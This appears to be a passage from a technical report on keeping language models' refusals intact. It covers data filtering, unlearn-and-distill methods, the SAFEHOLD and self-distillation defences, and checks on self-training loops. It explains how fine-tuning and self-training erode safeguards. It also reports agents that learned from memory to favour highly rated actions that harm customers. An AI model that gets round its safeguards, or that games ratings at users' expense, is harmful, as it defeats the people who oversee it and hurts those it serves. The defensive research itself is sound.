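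Filtering removes knowledge but does not make a model less willing to comply, which is its most important limit for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to retrain. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as attempting to comply with harmful requests. In the earlier formula for added danger, filtering lowers $s$, the share of attempts good enough to help. It does not stop $c$, the share of requests that the model attempts, from rising to 1.

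### A smaller reduction in a stronger model

Moonshot tried a similar approach with hacking skills in October 2026, using a far more capable model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased.

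Moonshot traced this to security material in the general text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and in the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

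According to Constantin, the older Kimi K3 scored 33%, so the score would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Maier welcomes the comparison because such comparisons are rare, but notes that 81% is still high for a model that anyone will be able to download.

The removal probably had such a modest effect for two reasons. Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so the model probably kept what it had learned about security in pretraining. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas knowledge about particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Filtering is therefore likely to work better for narrow bodies of fact than for skills that build on general ones.

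The comparison doesn't show how easily retraining could restore the missing 9.5 points, and outsiders can't check a score from an internal test. Moonshot justifies the release partly by saying that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is relative, so it has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues identified at OpenAI. If the best closed models keep improving, the standard permits increasingly dangerous releases.

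### Leaving a capability behind

A developer whose model already has dangerous knowledge can't filter the data it was trained on, but can train a new model to copy only its other knowledge. Using Korean as the test skill, Lee and colleagues showed that a new network can copy a model's lack of a skill without inheriting a hidden form of it. Developers don't normally have a model to copy that never learned the skill, so they also tried a more practical method, Unlearn-and-Distill.

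The first step is to suppress the unwanted skill in the existing model. They compared three ways of doing this:

- **Opposed goals:** train the model to predict wanted material well and unwanted material badly.
- **Maximum uncertainty:** train it to treat every next token as equally likely when the material is unwanted.
- **Scrambled states:** push its hidden states in a random direction when it reads unwanted material.

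All three are easy to reverse with further training. The second step makes the result more durable by training a new network, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's predictions on ordinary training text. These new networks relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

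The method depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic experiment, the maximum-uncertainty method left the teacher with 80% accuracy in addition and subtraction and 1.3% in multiplication and division. Scrambling the hidden states instead left the teacher with 62% in addition and subtraction and 6.8% in multiplication and division, and the student that copied this teacher was less resistant to relearning than the student that copied the maximum-uncertainty teacher.

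Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Instead of starting from random weights, the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, and $N$ is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a new network. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. The student is an exact copy of the old network when $\alpha = 0$ and an entirely new network when both coefficients are 1. In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds noise at 6% of the usual starting size.

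The damage affects both wanted and unwanted skills. The student then learns to match the suppressed model, usually until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on wanted material. Because the suppressed model no longer shows the unwanted skill, this training doesn't restore it.

More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labeling all of it.

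Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters and from skills that are easy to define. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, using questions about biology and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining.

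For a frontier model, 60% of the pretraining cost is still enormous. The method makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because suppressing the skill before distilling adds little to the cost.

Distilling an ordinary model that refuses would probably not be enough. The comparisons of base and safety-trained models showed that refusal training leaves many of a model's predictions about the later parts of a harmful answer largely unchanged. A student that matched those predictions on text about a harmful subject could learn the subject from them.

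### Holding refusals in place during training

Other defences leave the capability alone and try to stop training from changing refusals, which targets the fourth condition. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, designed one for companies that fine-tune coding models on customers' data. Their method, SAFEHOLD, requires the company to keep a frozen copy of the original model and eight trusted safety examples of its own. At every training step, it adds two goals to whatever the customer's data teach:

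- **Keep the opening:** match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible first token of the reply.
- **Complete the refusal:** learn to write the whole trusted refusal, not just its beginning.

The second goal is there because starting with a refusal does not always prevent harmful content later in the reply. Tian and colleagues examined a Qwen model whose safeguards they had damaged with harmful training data. For 32 requests, the model initially gave refusal a probability of at least 90%, but 22 of the replies still went on to harmful content. In the earlier experiments, a stock refusal at the start of the reply was usually enough to make even a base model decline, so harmful training can evidently damage more than the way a reply begins.

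SAFEHOLD lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. It beat five other defences by between 24 and 71 points, which implies that the weakest barely helped. Using both goals worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. Models with SAFEHOLD refused only 2.7% of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal. They also scored 10 points higher on a programming test than models with no defence, though this may mean only that SAFEHOLD limited the damage from bad data.

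Tian and colleagues tested protection against harmful data from customers, not against a model's own data over many rounds, but there is some reason to expect their method to help with both. In the recursive self-distillation experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that pushed the first few tokens towards refusing prevented the rise in compliance. SAFEHOLD's first goal has a similar effect, and a frozen copy would keep the reference point from drifting with the model.

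*Adversarial Self-Distillation* also uses a frozen copy, but it protects the model with the model's own refusals, much as ThinkSafe does. The frozen copy is given the plain harmful request and is used to correct the model's reply to a disguised one. At each position $t$ in that reply, training reduces the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$, where $p_t$ is the trained model's distribution over next tokens and $q_t$ is the frozen copy's.

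Suppose the trained model has an 80% chance of continuing a harmful answer and a 20% chance of turning back, while the frozen copy's chances are 1% and 99%. The divergence is then about 3.2. To save memory, the method tracks only the frozen copy's most likely tokens individually and groups the rest together.

The full objective has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_h + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_b.$$

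The first term averages the divergence over replies that a judge labels harmful. The second term does the same for ordinary requests, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Correcting the model on its own replies matters because a fixed set of refusals covers only a few paths through a conversation. The paper defines a recovery probability, the chance that a model returns to refusing from a given point in its reply. It proves that two models can fit the same fixed refusals equally well even if one always recovers from a harmful start and the other never does. The proof treats a model's predictions at different points as independent, but in a real network they share weights, so training on refusals can somewhat affect predictions at other points.

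In tests on two models, the method reduced successful attacks more than the best existing defence did, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models could also recover after starting a harmful answer, but they still refused some harmless requests. The tests covered disguised requests but not later retraining. The method leaves out requests that the frozen copy already answers when they are undisguised, so it can extend existing refusals to new situations but doesn't create refusals where the model had none.

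### Controlling the self-training loop

A developer who runs the loop can also add a fixed set of refusals to the data for every round. Training data made up only of mathematics or code has no refusals to reinforce, and a random sample of the model's replies may miss them if they are rare. The original model can write the set before training starts. The set also needs ordinary answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, to limit over-refusal.

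The developer should also check what the filter does to refusals. Running it on a small set of compliant replies and refusals before training estimates the fraction of each that it keeps, which are the two rates in the earlier filter formula. If it keeps 60% of the compliant replies and 20% of the refusals, each round would triple the odds of compliance. With exact copying, a model that complied with 1% of harmful requests would comply with about 21% after three rounds. One remedy is to send replies to harmful requests through a separate safety filter, so that refusals are never kept or removed based on a score for helpfulness or task completion.

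Filters can't detect forgetting, so the developer also needs to test the model regularly with harmful requests. Shao and colleagues did this during self-play, using a separate classifier to judge the responses. They used the tests only to measure the decline, but a developer could also use them to decide when to stop training or return to an earlier version.

A rule for accepting updates should compare each version with the original model. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than one point from the previous round. Twenty such updates could lower it by 20 points. Small losses are also hard to detect in a single round. On a test of 500 requests, a one-point drop is only five replies and could easily be chance, but a total drop of ten points is 50 replies and is much less likely to be.

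The tests also have to be frequent, because safety can decline suddenly. In the customer-service simulation, it collapsed within the ten rounds between two tests.

The judge should stay the same throughout, for the reasons Gong and colleagues give. Training should never optimize the model for that judge's scores, so the filter should use a different judge. A second set of requests that changes over time can help catch failures that the fixed test misses.

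### Repairs after the damage

Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the systems that had become less safe. They gave one self-trained model brief safety training and added cautionary instructions to two other systems. The table shows how much of the loss each repair recovered. The first row gives the percentage of replies judged safe, and the other two give the percentage of requests for malicious software that the system refused.

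| What changed | Original | After the change | After the repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through self-play | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72% |
| Stored notes on past work | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
| Workflow for combining answers | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

Safety training seems to have worked best, but the evidence is weak. The 3.25-point improvement is a difference of 13 replies on a 400-request test, which is within the usual sampling error. The original loss was also small compared with the losses in the other two rows.

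Telling the second system to treat its notes only as reference material also lowered the rate of successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. In a related experiment, agents had learned from their records to favour whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the customer. A similar instruction cut their unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, but none of them had behaved unsafely without memory. Clearing the memory may therefore work better than a warning for this kind of damage, though the agent would lose what it had learned.

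A self-improving agent can also pick up risks from outside software that it adds to its tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular programs and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious agent refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, still missing almost a third of the malicious programs. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose scanning each tool automatically before the agent stores it and checking it again when the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

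These repairs all came after the damage, and none restored the original level of safety. SAFEHOLD's results suggest that protecting refusals during training may work better, although nobody has compared the two approaches on the same self-trained model.

### Screening data and results in hosted fine-tuning

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect customers' data before training. This should catch openly harmful examples, but the subject of an example is a poor guide to how much damage it would do. Tian and colleagues trained a coding model on three sets of harmful examples, two about code and one about general subjects. The general set weakened the model's refusals of malicious coding requests the most, so a company that checked a programmer's data only for dangerous code would have missed the most damaging set.

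Screening is even less useful when every example looks safe. Training a model on ordinary requests with helpful answers can weaken its refusals, and so can training it on another model's refusals. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer may submit a grading rule and no answers. The company could check this rule, like a developer's own filter, by seeing how it scores refusals of harmful requests.

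The more dependable check is to test the finished model before the customer can use it. The company still has the original version, so it can give both versions the same harmful requests and withhold the new one if its refusals have weakened too much. It can also run its usual filters around the model, which would limit the harm from any weakening the tests missed.

### What each defence needs

The defences differ most in whose cooperation they need. Filtering and distillation change what the weights contain, so they can still help after someone else obtains the model. The other defences work only if whoever trains the model wants to keep its refusals.

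| Defence | What it needs | Whom it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Training from scratch and a way to identify dangerous text | Anyone, including people with the weights | Knowledge from outside sources |
| Unlearning and distillation | A large share of the cost of pretraining | Anyone, including people with the weights | Little evidence from large models |
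| SAFEHOLD | Control of training, a frozen copy and a few trusted examples | Customers of a fine-tuning service | No effect on training done elsewhere |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation | Control of training, a judge and disguised requests | Users who disguise harmful requests | Some over-refusal |
| Controls on the loop | Refusal examples, fixed tests and a separate judge | The developer's own mistakes | No effect on deliberate removal |

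Even defences meant for open-weight models need careful testing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluated three open-weight models and found their safeguards considerably weaker than tests of harmful retraining alone would suggest.

The cheaper defences in the lower half of the table are a reasonable place to start against accidental loss of safeguards, because the developer wants them to succeed and nobody is trying to get around them. Fixed tests and a frozen copy of the original model cost little compared with training, and a developer can add them to an existing model.

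A developer who plans to publish the weights can't rely on these, because anyone who retrains the model can leave them out. Only the measures in the first two rows offer much protection in that case, and both require expensive work before release. For filtering, the developer must decide before pretraining begins what the model should never learn.
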